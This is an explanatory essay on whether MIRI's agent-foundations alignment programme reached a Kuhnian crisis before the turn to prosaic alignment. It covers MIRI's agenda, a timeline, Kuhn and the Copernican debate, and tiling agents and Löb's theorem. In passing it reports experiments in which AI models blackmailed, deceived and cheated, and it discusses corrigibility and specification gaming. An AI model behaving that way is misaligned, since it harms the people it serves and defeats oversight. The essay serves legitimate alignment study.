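# Whether agent-foundations alignment research reached a paradigm crisis before the prosaic turn

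## Agent foundations, prosaic alignment and the order of events

The alignment problem is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that reliably do what is good for people, including in situations their designers did not foresee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, illustrates the problem in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom follows his instruction but keeps fetching water until the room floods. A much more capable system would have many more ways to satisfy an instruction while defeating its purpose. Experiments designed to provoke such failures have already produced milder ones. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a news article in Transformer, lists blackmail, deception and cheating.

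Agent foundations research seeks a general mathematical theory of agents (how they reason, decide and trust themselves) as groundwork for alignment. Prosaic alignment tries to align AI built with known machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Most alignment researchers and most of the money have moved to the prosaic side, a shift called the prosaic turn here. Agent foundations may by then have reached what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis, a widespread loss of confidence in a shared way of working, or it may have lost researchers and funding for other reasons.

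### MIRI and its 2014 agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. According to its 2024 Mission and Strategy Update, MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk, and made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

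The programme received its standard statement in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They broke the task into three questions: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates with its programmers while they correct their inevitable mistakes. Under these they placed six research topics:

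- Realistic world-models: how an agent that is part of the physical world can learn about that world and locate in it the things its goals refer to.
- Decision theory: what "the best available action" means for an agent whose program already fixes what it will do.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about mathematical facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed.
- Vingean reflection (after the novelist Vernor Vinge): how an agent can have grounds to trust a successor too intelligent for it to predict in detail.
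- Error tolerance: how to design an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown, a property called corrigibility.
- Value specification: how a system could learn what its operators want, when nobody can write that out in full.

World-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection all concern whether an agent can reliably pursue any goal at all. Soares and Fallenstein chose this emphasis because they thought this part of the problem offered the most questions that people could work on immediately. They also wanted topics that few others were studying, that served alignment more than AI in general, and that would be unsafe to hand over to an AI. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial for reliable software, because an active community was already working on it.

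They also conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty might look to a reader like general AI theory with no special bearing on alignment, and that it was "less clear" whether the problems could be fully solved than whether researchers could make progress on them. The document therefore promised only progress, so anyone who later judges that the programme failed has to say which promise it broke.

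### Why theory was supposed to come first

Soares and Fallenstein did not believe that testing could establish the safety of a very capable system. One of their examples was an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have found this solution. A system smarter than its programmers could be expected to find stranger ones, perhaps only after leaving the test environment.

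They wanted a formal understanding in addition to tests, and they divided it into two parts: knowing precisely what problem the system should solve, and knowing why this particular system solves it. Work on the first part could begin at once, but work on the second would have to wait until such systems existed.

Agent-foundations researchers took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the end. No computer can build the full tree, but it defines what practical shortcuts approximate. Without that idea, the researchers argued, it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut. They wanted the same kind of foundation for general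 intelligence. They acknowledged that in many fields the application had come before the theory, but claimed that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes kill people. They did not expect AI research to produce those insights by default, since methods that nobody properly understood might be enough to reach superintelligence.

MIRI later called this kind of work deconfusion, which its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* described as making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. In MIRI's example, a child who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused about infinity, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid that confusion because Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that anyone can learn. MIRI suspected that people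 were still similarly confused about "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task. Solving the agenda's problems would give future developers a clear view of what they had to do, though it would not directly tell them how to build an aligned system.

Yudkowsky made the case in a fictional 2018 dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", set in a world where people want to land on the Moon but have neither Newtonian mechanics nor calculus. A researcher is studying how an ideal cannon could fire a ball that circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Her visitor objects that nobody will fly to the Moon by cannon. She agrees, but replies that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The cannonball stands for MIRI's simplified mathematical agents. An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and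 alignment theory*, used the same comparison and separated finding the path from two other tasks, reaching escape velocity safely and choosing where to land.

The comparison makes MIRI's view clear, but it assumes that experiments with existing machines could not supply the missing concepts, which critics dispute. A commenter raised this objection as soon as the agenda appeared, in the online discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*. The commenter doubted that a useful theory of safety could precede advanced capability, thought that the two "must co-evolve", and reported that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

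Another difficulty with deconfusion as a goal is that outsiders have trouble telling whether it is succeeding or failing. MIRI said in 2018 that, for the moment, one had to discern the gain in understanding from its newer research mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

### Prosaic alignment as a prediction and as a strategy

Paul Christiano had co-written several agent-foundations papers before he argued for a different approach in November 2016. He wrote about "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by the former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes the definition of prosaic AGI as one "which doesn’t reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning such a system.

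Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. He noted that over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of how to think. He argued that researchers could start working on alignment immediately, because any plausible approach would depend little on the details they had yet to learn. He did not claim that anyone knew how to align prosaic AGI. Some people at MIRI thought the task was probably infeasible, and Christiano replied that this would be very hard to establish because it would mean ruling out every possible solution. If the task was infeasible, he added, strong evidence of that would be worth having, because the world would then need to coordinate to avoid catastrophe.

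The case for prosaic alignment makes a prediction, that known methods may lead to general AI, and a separable claim about research strategy, that people should study how to align such systems directly. MIRI never needed to deny the prediction. It had already allowed in its 2014 agenda that poorly understood heuristics might produce superintelligence. In a 2016 conference talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI said it was plausible that future general systems would share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a MIRI agenda for that case, surveying eight research areas. MIRI disagreed mainly with the strategy. In 2018 it wrote that an AGI built on principles similar to those of the systems of the time would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major gains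 in robustness.

Ngo's position shows that the claims are separable. He thinks Christiano's prediction proved correct but that Christiano never found a defensible strategy to go with it. He is also enthusiastic about agent foundations as a means of aligning neural networks that companies will build anyway. So the success of large language models is strong evidence for Christiano's prediction but rather weak evidence that the theoretical programme was failing by its own standards, though it is relevant to how long that programme had to produce results.

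### What came before what

The main events run as follows.

- 2013: MIRI makes agent foundations its focus.
- December 2014: MIRI publishes the agenda, under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".
- December 2015: OpenAI's founders announce the company, then a nonprofit laboratory.
- June 2016: Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, list five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems.
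- July 2016: MIRI announces the new title "Agent Foundations", to distinguish the agenda from its parallel one on machine learning, in an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).
- November 2016: Christiano argues for work on prosaic AGI.
- 2017: MIRI moves its main effort to new, engineering-heavy directions and continues agent foundations beside them.
- November 2018: MIRI explains its decision to keep most new results private.
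- December 2020: MIRI's leaders give up their main hopes for the 2017 directions, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020).
- June 2022: Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: MIRI begins to put policy and public communication ahead of research.
- June 2024: the agent-foundations team leaves MIRI.
- 2026: Ngo makes his case for applying agent foundations to neural networks.

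Whether a crisis came "before the prosaic turn" depends on the date one gives to the turn, and there are two reasonable choices.

Ngo supports the earlier date. He describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic and empirical work that began around the time of OpenAI's founding, when Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder, was also becoming active. He counts *Concrete Problems* as an early step. It was written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Christiano. By about 2018 three related proposals for supervising advanced machine-learning systems were in circulation. If this was the turn, it preceded any admission of failure by MIRI. In November 2018 the institute still called the problems of embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about, and smaller than it) a major focus, and it listed several agent-foundations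 results among its achievements. Its admission of failure in December 2020 concerned the 2017 directions, not agent foundations.

A later date for the turn can also be defended. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, and by then prosaic methods were part of a mass-market product. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written after the release, described all the laboratories as using some variant of training on human raters' judgements to align their current models. If the turn means when prosaic work became dominant, it came after the admission of 2020 and after MIRI's writings of 2021–2022, which described the whole field, MIRI included, as having made little progress relative to what was required.

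The earlier date is the relevant one for explaining why researchers first chose prosaic work, because people who changed direction in 2016 were not responding to an announcement made in 2020. The later date matters more for explaining why agent foundations did not regain its place. But the order of events doesn't establish the cause in either case. Researchers can lose confidence in a programme years before its leading institution says anything, and the institution can abandon a project for reasons that did not influence people elsewhere.

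There are four possible explanations for the decline of agent-foundations research. One is a crisis in Kuhn's sense, in which researchers lost confidence because the programme's central problems resisted solution. Another is that the research may have been sound but too slow for the time available. MIRI gave a reason of this kind in 2024, when it reported that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Funders who preferred other work could also have left a viable programme unable to hire or keep people. Finally, a few of MIRI's leaders may have changed their minds. Because MIRI wrote the agenda and employed the team, their decision could look from outside like the collapse of a field. These explanations can overlap, because a judgement that work is going too slowly depends both on how hard the problems are and on how many years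 one thinks remain.

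## What Kuhn meant by a crisis, and how to test for one here

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a science alternates between long periods of work within an accepted framework and rarer breaks in which researchers replace that framework. He used "crisis" for the loss of confidence that usually comes before such a break. A research programme can stall, lose its funding or disappoint its founders without going through a crisis in this sense.

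### Paradigms, puzzles and anomalies

Kuhn called the framework a paradigm. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses of the word in the book, and Kuhn reduced them to two in a 1969 postscript. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share, including beliefs, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete solved problem that they use as a model for solving others.

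Kuhn called work under a paradigm "normal science". Most of it consists of solving puzzles, which are problems that researchers expect to solve with the methods they already have. Researchers take the paradigm for granted, so if someone fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the person and not the theory. Kuhn cited the proverb that a poor carpenter blames his tools.

An anomaly is a result that goes against what the paradigm led researchers to expect. Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* gives the discovery of X-rays in 1895 as one example. Wilhelm Röntgen was making a routine study of cathode rays when he noticed a screen glowing at some distance from his shielded apparatus. No accepted theory ruled out X-rays, but laboratories all over Europe had been using similar equipment on the assumption that it did not emit them, and Lord Kelvin at first thought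 the discovery was a hoax. Kuhn concluded that an anomaly appears only against the background of a paradigm, and that a more precise paradigm makes anomalies easier to notice.

Whether a difficulty counts as a puzzle or as evidence against the theory depends partly on who is looking. Every paradigm leaves some problems unsolved, and scientists are often willing to wait for a solution. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory, so the law did not need changing. Astronomers also knew that Mercury did not move quite as Newton's theory required, but they set the problem aside until general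 relativity resolved it. Kuhn noted that the problem had played no part in causing the crisis that came before general relativity.

Kuhn had no general rule for when an anomaly becomes serious enough to cause a crisis, but he described several circumstances that can make it so. The anomaly may contradict a basic principle of the theory, or it may block an application that people urgently need. New techniques can make a long-standing minor anomaly serious. Experts may also have failed to resolve the anomaly for a very long time. In astronomy that meant centuries, whereas MIRI made agent foundations its focus only in 2013, so the age of the field's open problems is by itself weak evidence of a crisis.

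### How a crisis develops and ends

According to Kuhn, every crisis begins with a blurring of the paradigm. Researchers modify the theory in different ways to solve a stubborn problem, each with partial success, until they no longer agree on what the theory is. Chemists around 1770 still explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly released, but there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists studying gases.

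Kuhn's signs of crisis include competing versions of a theory, a willingness to try anything, open discontent, and a turn to philosophy and to debate over fundamentals. Shortly before Werner Heisenberg published his new quantum mechanics in 1925, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was too difficult for him and that he wished he had been a movie comedian. Less than five months later, he wrote that Heisenberg's work had restored his "hope and joy in life". Kuhn warned that such frank admissions are extremely rare, so a historian who finds none cannot conclude that there was no crisis.

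A crisis can end in three ways. Normal methods may solve the problem. Researchers may decide that nobody can solve it with the tools of the day and leave it to a later generation. Or a new candidate for paradigm may appear, and they fight over whether to accept it. Kuhn insisted that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have compared it with a rival and accepted the rival, however badly the old one fits the world. In his view, someone who abandons a paradigm without replacing it has left science.

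In 1969 Kuhn softened parts of this account, writing that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but need not. He added that the cause of a crisis can lie outside the community that experiences it, as with a new instrument such as the electron microscope or new laws from a neighbouring specialty. Progress in machine learning could therefore have undermined confidence in agent foundations without anything going wrong in the programme's own mathematics.

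### Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus

In the second century AD Ptolemy modelled each planet's motion with a combination of circles. In the basic arrangement, the planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. The predictions were very good, but they never quite matched the best observations. Kuhn described the remaining errors as the puzzles of normal astronomy. Ptolemy's successors had every reason to expect to solve them, because they could always remove any one discrepancy by adjusting the circles.

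In Kuhn's account, the errors became evidence against the system only when astronomers saw the combined result of all the adjustments. The system was growing complicated much faster than it was growing accurate, and an error corrected in one place was likely to turn up in another. By the early sixteenth century, he wrote, a growing number of Europe's best astronomers recognised that the paradigm was failing at its own traditional problems. Copernicus treated the errors as evidence against Ptolemy, though most earlier astronomers had treated them as puzzles. Pressure for calendar reform made one of the traditional problems more urgent, but Kuhn considered the technical breakdown the core of the crisis. Astronomers had ignored the Sun-centred system that Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC, when the Earth-centred system had no failures that his could repair.

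The astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich looked for this crisis and could not find it. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), he computed where the planets really were in the sixteenth century and compared these positions with the predictions published by Johannes Stoeffler, who used Ptolemy's system, and Johannes Stadius, who used Copernicus's. The largest errors were about the same size in both sets. For Mars, they were about 5 degrees in Stoeffler's predictions and nearly 5 degrees in Stadius's.

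Gingerich also recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard tables of the thirteenth century, and found that they used Ptolemy's original scheme, with a single epicycle for each outer planet. Stoeffler's predictions agreed with them so closely that he must have used the same scheme. Astronomers had therefore not been adding epicycles to epicycles. Copernicus needed 18 circles for the planets' motions in longitude, while Ptolemy needed 15. Gingerich thought Copernicus had an aesthetic motive. The Copernican system fixes the sizes of the planets' orbits relative to one another, while Ptolemy's lets an astronomer scale each one separately. But Ptolemy's system had had that defect since about AD 150, so the defect cannot explain a crisis that began around 1500.

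Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988), defended Kuhn. He argued that the errors in the Copernican tables are evidence of how well the new system worked, but don't settle whether astronomers had lost faith in the old one. Copernicus may have seen more room for improvement in his own system than in the old one. Griffiths added that Kuhn had never equated complexity with the number of circles. He traced the complexity to a rivalry between astronomers who used epicycles and those who used only concentric spheres, one of whom assumed 79 spheres.

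These replies show that Gingerich did not rule out a crisis, but they give little evidence that there was one. Griffiths conceded that the history of astronomy Kuhn relied on does not conclusively support the claim of growing complexity. The revival of the spheres that he cited also came shortly before Copernicus died, so it is unlikely to have prompted a theory that Copernicus had sketched in an earlier manuscript.

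The Ptolemaic case therefore illustrates the difference between a puzzle and an anomaly better than it proves that crises occur. Gingerich suggested that Copernicus's insight came first, and that people assembled the facts, "and even the crisis", afterwards to support the new view. Accounts of agent foundations written after ChatGPT may have the same fault, so what researchers wrote at the time deserves more weight than what they remembered later.

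### Five tests

Kuhn's account yields five questions to put to the history of agent foundations.

1. Did its researchers share a paradigm, with common model solutions, concepts and standards for good work?
2. Did results contradict what that paradigm had led them to expect?
3. Did they lose confidence in the methods themselves, and not only in their institution or in the time available?
4. Did a rival approach handle the problems on which the old one had failed?
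5. Did researchers move to the rival for that reason?

A crisis requires a yes to the first three questions. The questions about a rival concern how a crisis ended, since a crisis can also end with researchers shelving their problems for a later generation. If researchers moved to prosaic alignment while still trusting the methods of agent foundations, the field changed direction without a crisis.

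An open problem doesn't count as a contradicted expectation. Kuhn wrote that failure with a new kind of problem is often disappointing but "never surprising". In his historical cases, the failures were painful because scientists had considered the problems solved or nearly solved. Soares and Fallenstein made no such claim in 2014 and promised only progress. The Löbian obstacle, which limits how far a proof-based agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does, would be an anomaly only if researchers had expected their methods to overcome it and then found that they could not. Showing this requires a record of what they expected beforehand.

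Loss of confidence is harder to identify, because people give similar explanations for different judgements. A researcher who thinks the work will not be finished in time may still consider the methods sound. Another may think that twenty more years would make no difference. The pessimism about timing that MIRI reported in 2024 is compatible with either view.

### Whether a preparadigmatic field can have a crisis

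Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, and if they are right, agent foundations had no paradigm to lose confidence in. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note by Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, explains that researchers in such a field have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although they broadly agree on the phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. In computational complexity theory, by contrast, a trained reader can tell what type of result a paper contains and how that result bears on the field's main questions.

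This objection also weakens Kuhn's signs of crisis as evidence. Where no paradigm exists, competing schools routinely argue about fundamentals. Kuhn thought that research in a crisis closely resembles research before a first mature paradigm, except that in a crisis the area of disagreement is smaller and better defined. Agent-foundations researchers were doing philosophy from the beginning, most plainly in their work on decision theory, so the fact that they were still doing it a few years later does not show that the field had entered a crisis.

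Kuhn's 1969 postscript contains a good reply. He wrote that even the competing schools of an early science have paradigms. When the science matures, it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. He added that a revolution can occur in a community of fewer than twenty-five people without looking like one to outsiders. He advised historians to identify the community first, for instance by checking who reads whose drafts and who attends which meetings, and only then to ask what its members share.

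By that procedure, the community to examine is the small group that worked on MIRI's agenda, rather than all of alignment research. Its members shared a model solution (Shannon's idealised chess player), a list of problems, and a preference for formal results about simplified agents. That amounts to a paradigm of the early, looser kind.

So a crisis was possible, but it is harder to demonstrate in this kind of paradigm. Because the paradigm didn't guarantee solutions, there were fewer expectations for results to contradict. Demonstrating a crisis also requires evidence of a change, such as researchers trusting their methods less at the end than at the start, and not just evidence of disagreement.

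Alignment researchers also disagree about what a paradigm would be. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, an online post, recalls a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth about "natural abstraction", roughly the idea that very different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts. Wentworth did not consider natural abstraction a good paradigm, but thought it likely to produce a better one. He guessed that the field might be three paradigms away from the right one. The post recommends asking whether a line of research will lead to better paradigms, as well as whether it makes progress on its current problems.

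One commenter there argued that solved problems are what establish a paradigm, because a group can agree that something works much more easily than it can agree on what that thing is. The two standards could lead to opposite conclusions about agent foundations, since a programme might solve few of its problems and still lead to a better programme. Kuhn's usage is closer to the commenter's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm's function is to supply puzzles and the tools for solving them.

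### The comparison with mathematics

Another objection is that agent foundations is the wrong sort of subject to have anomalies. Alex and Elizabeth discuss this in an online dialogue about how paradigms form. Alex, who had been thinking about what a paradigm for agent foundations would be, considers the subject more like mathematics than science. A physicist can compare a prediction about a falling apple with what the apple does, but nobody can check a definition of "agent" that way.

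Alex's main example is Alan Turing's work on computation. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians agreed that there were calculations a person could carry out, which they called "effective methods", but they were still looking for a formal definition and had proposed several. Turing then described an abstract machine that models someone following an algorithm, and other mathematicians found it compelling. Within a few years they had proved that the other proposed definitions were either equivalent to his or covered only part of what his did.

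Shannon similarly derived his definition of information from intuitively satisfying axioms and proved theorems that would clearly help people build communications systems. Neither he nor Turing was trying to predict an empirical phenomenon. Alex expects that if agent foundations gets a paradigm, it will come from a framework that readers immediately recognise as right. When Elizabeth asked whether the field was already reducing anyone's confusion, Alex said no.

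Even if agent foundations makes hardly any predictions, and so has hardly any failed ones, a theorem can still show that its researchers' expectations were wrong, as has happened in mathematics. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary means. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. His proof showed, without any observation, that Hilbert's programme in its original form could not reach its stated goal.

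Agent foundations had stated goals too, namely a precise formulation of the problem and the clearer concepts that MIRI called deconfusion. A result would count against the programme if it showed that these goals were unattainable or that formal models of idealised agents could not lead to them. Missing the goals by a certain year is much weaker evidence, since mathematicians also spent some time on unsatisfactory definitions of an effective method before Turing found one they accepted.

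The comparison with Turing is hard to apply while the programme is still running. If success means producing a framework that convinces nearly everyone, a programme close to success may look the same as a hopeless one until the framework appears. The researchers' own judgements of their methods therefore matter more as evidence, though they are harder to interpret than a failed prediction would be.

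### Doubts about using Kuhn at all

Some alignment researchers think their colleagues overrate Kuhn. They point out that not all philosophers and historians accept his ideas, which have little clear empirical support beyond the cases in his book. The argument over Copernicus suggests that even those cases are weaker than they look. One critic would take the scheme more seriously if someone defined "paradigm" and "normal science" in measurable terms and tested them on data from the 1960s onward.

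These critics also see a difference in purpose. Much of Kuhn's book is about sciences that aim at discovery, where people can disagree about what counts as an explanation. Alignment researchers want to produce a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and they agree on that goal much more than on how to reach it. The critics also expect theories of agents to resemble biology more than physics, with fewer elegant laws and more work on detailed mechanisms.

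A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* worried that people who hear "pre-paradigmatic" will dismiss the work as years of sitting around confused. The commenter also wanted researchers to state the goals of agent foundations more precisely. Doing so would also make it easier to tell whether the programme had failed.

Kuhn was puzzled by readers who applied his theses to many other fields. Historians of literature, music and politics had long divided their subjects into periods separated by breaks, and he had borrowed the idea from them. He also wanted to explain how the developed sciences differ from other activities. Those sciences have few competing schools, and only members of a community judge its work. Agent foundations fits this description badly, because it depended on outside donors and competed with other approaches to alignment from early on.

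The difference in purpose matters most for the question of a crisis, because agent foundations was supposed to deliver its results before anyone built a superintelligence. If its researchers came to expect superintelligence sooner, they could have had good reason to leave even though their methods were as sound as before. Kuhn thought that in a mature science, outside pressures mainly affect when a breakdown comes and where it first appears. His scheme has no category for researchers who leave for lack of time, so a shortage of time has to count as a separate explanation, not a kind of crisis.

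### Whether leaving was justified

Whether there was a crisis depends on what researchers believed and did. This is separate from whether they were right to abandon agent foundations, which depends on the merits of the research and of the alternatives. Critics accused Kuhn of confusing description with prescription. He replied that a theory of how science succeeds has consequences for how scientists should behave, and that the behaviour of successful scientists is evidence for the theory.

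Even if this is true in general, a particular group of scientists can make a good choice for bad reasons. According to *The case of early Copernicanism* (Crupi, 2023), much historical and philosophical research has converged on the claim that the Copernicans up to Kepler and Galileo were right about the solar system but had no compelling reasons for their position. The majority can also be right to wait, as it was with the lunar discrepancy, when those who kept Newton's law for sixty years turned out to be correct.

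A researcher who left agent foundations in 2016 could have based that decision only on the theorems and arguments available then, not on the later success of language models. Another researcher could reasonably have stayed in 2016 and left in 2022 because they had come to expect superintelligence much sooner, even though their opinion of the mathematics had not changed.

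## The technical record: self-trust and uncertainty about mathematics

By 2016, the most developed theorems in agent foundations concerned two topics from the 2014 agenda, Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty. The topics are closely related because an agent that builds a smarter successor has to trust reasoning it cannot carry out itself, much as a mathematician who expects to know more next year has to trust her own future beliefs.

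### The tiling problem

Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own program or build another system to take over its work. If it had to check every action of the new system in advance, the new system could do nothing that the old one had not already thought of. To gain anything from a more capable successor, the old system must approve it on general grounds, such as the successor's goals and reasoning.

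*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains why this matters for safety. A system that starts out with good safeguards may later have reasons to remove them, so its designers need to know which properties it would choose to keep. The paper defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other.

The mathematical work began with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013). A tiling agent uses a decision rule that approves building agents much like itself, with similar goals. Those agents approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. A rule that approved everything would also tile, so the problem is to find a rule that approves successors for good reasons.

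These agents act only on proofs. MIRI's researchers did not expect real AI systems to work this way. They used logic because, unlike probability theory at the time, it had well-developed tools for describing systems that reason about themselves.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So T can prove that its own proofs of φ are reliable only when it can prove φ anyway.

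The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let T\* be T with the added assumption that φ is false. T\* can then deduce that T does not prove φ. Adding the denial of φ to T causes a contradiction only if T proves φ, so T\* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, T\* must be inconsistent. The denial of φ therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

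The difficulty for tiling agents arises when a parent agent considers building a child that reasons as it does.

1. The parent performs an action only if it can prove, in T, that the action achieves its goal.
2. The child would have the same goal and follow the same rule, also using T. The parent cannot predict which action the child will choose.
3. The parent does know that the child will perform an action *b* only after proving in T that *b* achieves the goal.
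4. To approve the child, the parent must get from "T proves that *b* achieves the goal" to "*b* achieves the goal". It must do this inside T, for every *b* that the child might choose.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that this step is valid for *b*, then T already proves that *b* achieves the goal.
6. The same holds for every *b*, including actions that would ruin the goal. So either every available action achieves the goal, or T proves falsehoods.

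A parent with a sound theory (one that proves only truths) therefore cannot approve the child on these grounds, although the child is as reliable as the parent. The *Tiling Agents* topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, calls the inability to form this kind of trust the "Löbian obstacle". Löb's theorem also has constructive uses, since programs can use it to prove that they will cooperate with each other.

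A person who believes T's axioms will probably feel entitled to trust T's proofs as well. That is reasonable, but T can't prove its own soundness, so adding it as an axiom gives a stronger theory. This suggests a partial solution. Call the original theory T0. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms saying that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same axioms about T1, and so on up to T5. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T5 from proving that whatever T4 proves is true, because they are different theories.

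An agent that reasons in T5 can thus approve a successor that reasons in T4, whose own successor must use T3, and so on down to T0. After five rewrites the agent has no lower theory to trust, so it can't approve a sixth rewrite, however good the design is. Starting at level 500 would only postpone the problem. Each rewrite also leaves the agent able to prove less, although the purpose of rewriting was to improve it.

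### Attempts that kept proofs

One response was to remove the bottom of the chain by using an endless descending sequence of theories, each proving that the next is sound, so that no agent would ever reach level 0. But Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that none of the theories in such a sequence can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can hold only in non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones.

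Yudkowsky's 2013 note *The Procrastination Paradox* describes what could go wrong in practice. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way about the next, and none of them ever presses it. An agent can therefore fail by trusting its successors too much as well as too little, and a satisfactory solution would have to avoid both.

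Fallenstein found another method, parametric polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same theory containing an unspecified whole number κ. When an agent accepts a successor's conclusion, it replaces κ with κ − 1. The agents no longer have to use visibly weaker theories, but the level of trust still falls each time κ is lowered.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded that technical methods could avoid the Löbian obstacle but only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. They described their extension to uncertain environments as very crude, and they left open what decision rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it reasons with probabilities.

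### Probabilities in place of proofs

Armstrong had noticed that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. According to Demski and colleagues, he did not follow this with a positive result about tiling. Researchers first needed a probabilistic system that could refer to itself without contradiction.

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent theory rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is false". *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaced truth with a function P that gives every statement a probability, including statements about P. The paper proved that some such function satisfies a reflection principle. If the probability of φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then P assigns probability 1 to the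 statement that it does.

The liar sentence does not cause a contradiction in this setting. Take a sentence that is true exactly when P gives it a probability below 0.5. If P gave it 0.6, the reflection principle would make P assign probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability is above 0.5. The sentence would then be false with probability 1, which contradicts the 0.6. A value below 0.5 fails in a similar way, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that this value lies within any given interval around 0.5, however narrow, but not to the claim that it is exactly 0.5.

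This removed the main logical objection to a reasoner that describes its own beliefs. However, no program can compute P, because P gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement that the axioms refute, and no algorithm can separate those two classes. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that P exists but doesn't give a way to find it. The paper also didn't provide a rule for choosing actions or approving successors.

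Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with agents that have to predict other agents as powerful as themselves. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program return 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even when the program uses the same oracle. When the probability equals *p*, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a contradiction when, for example, a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent.

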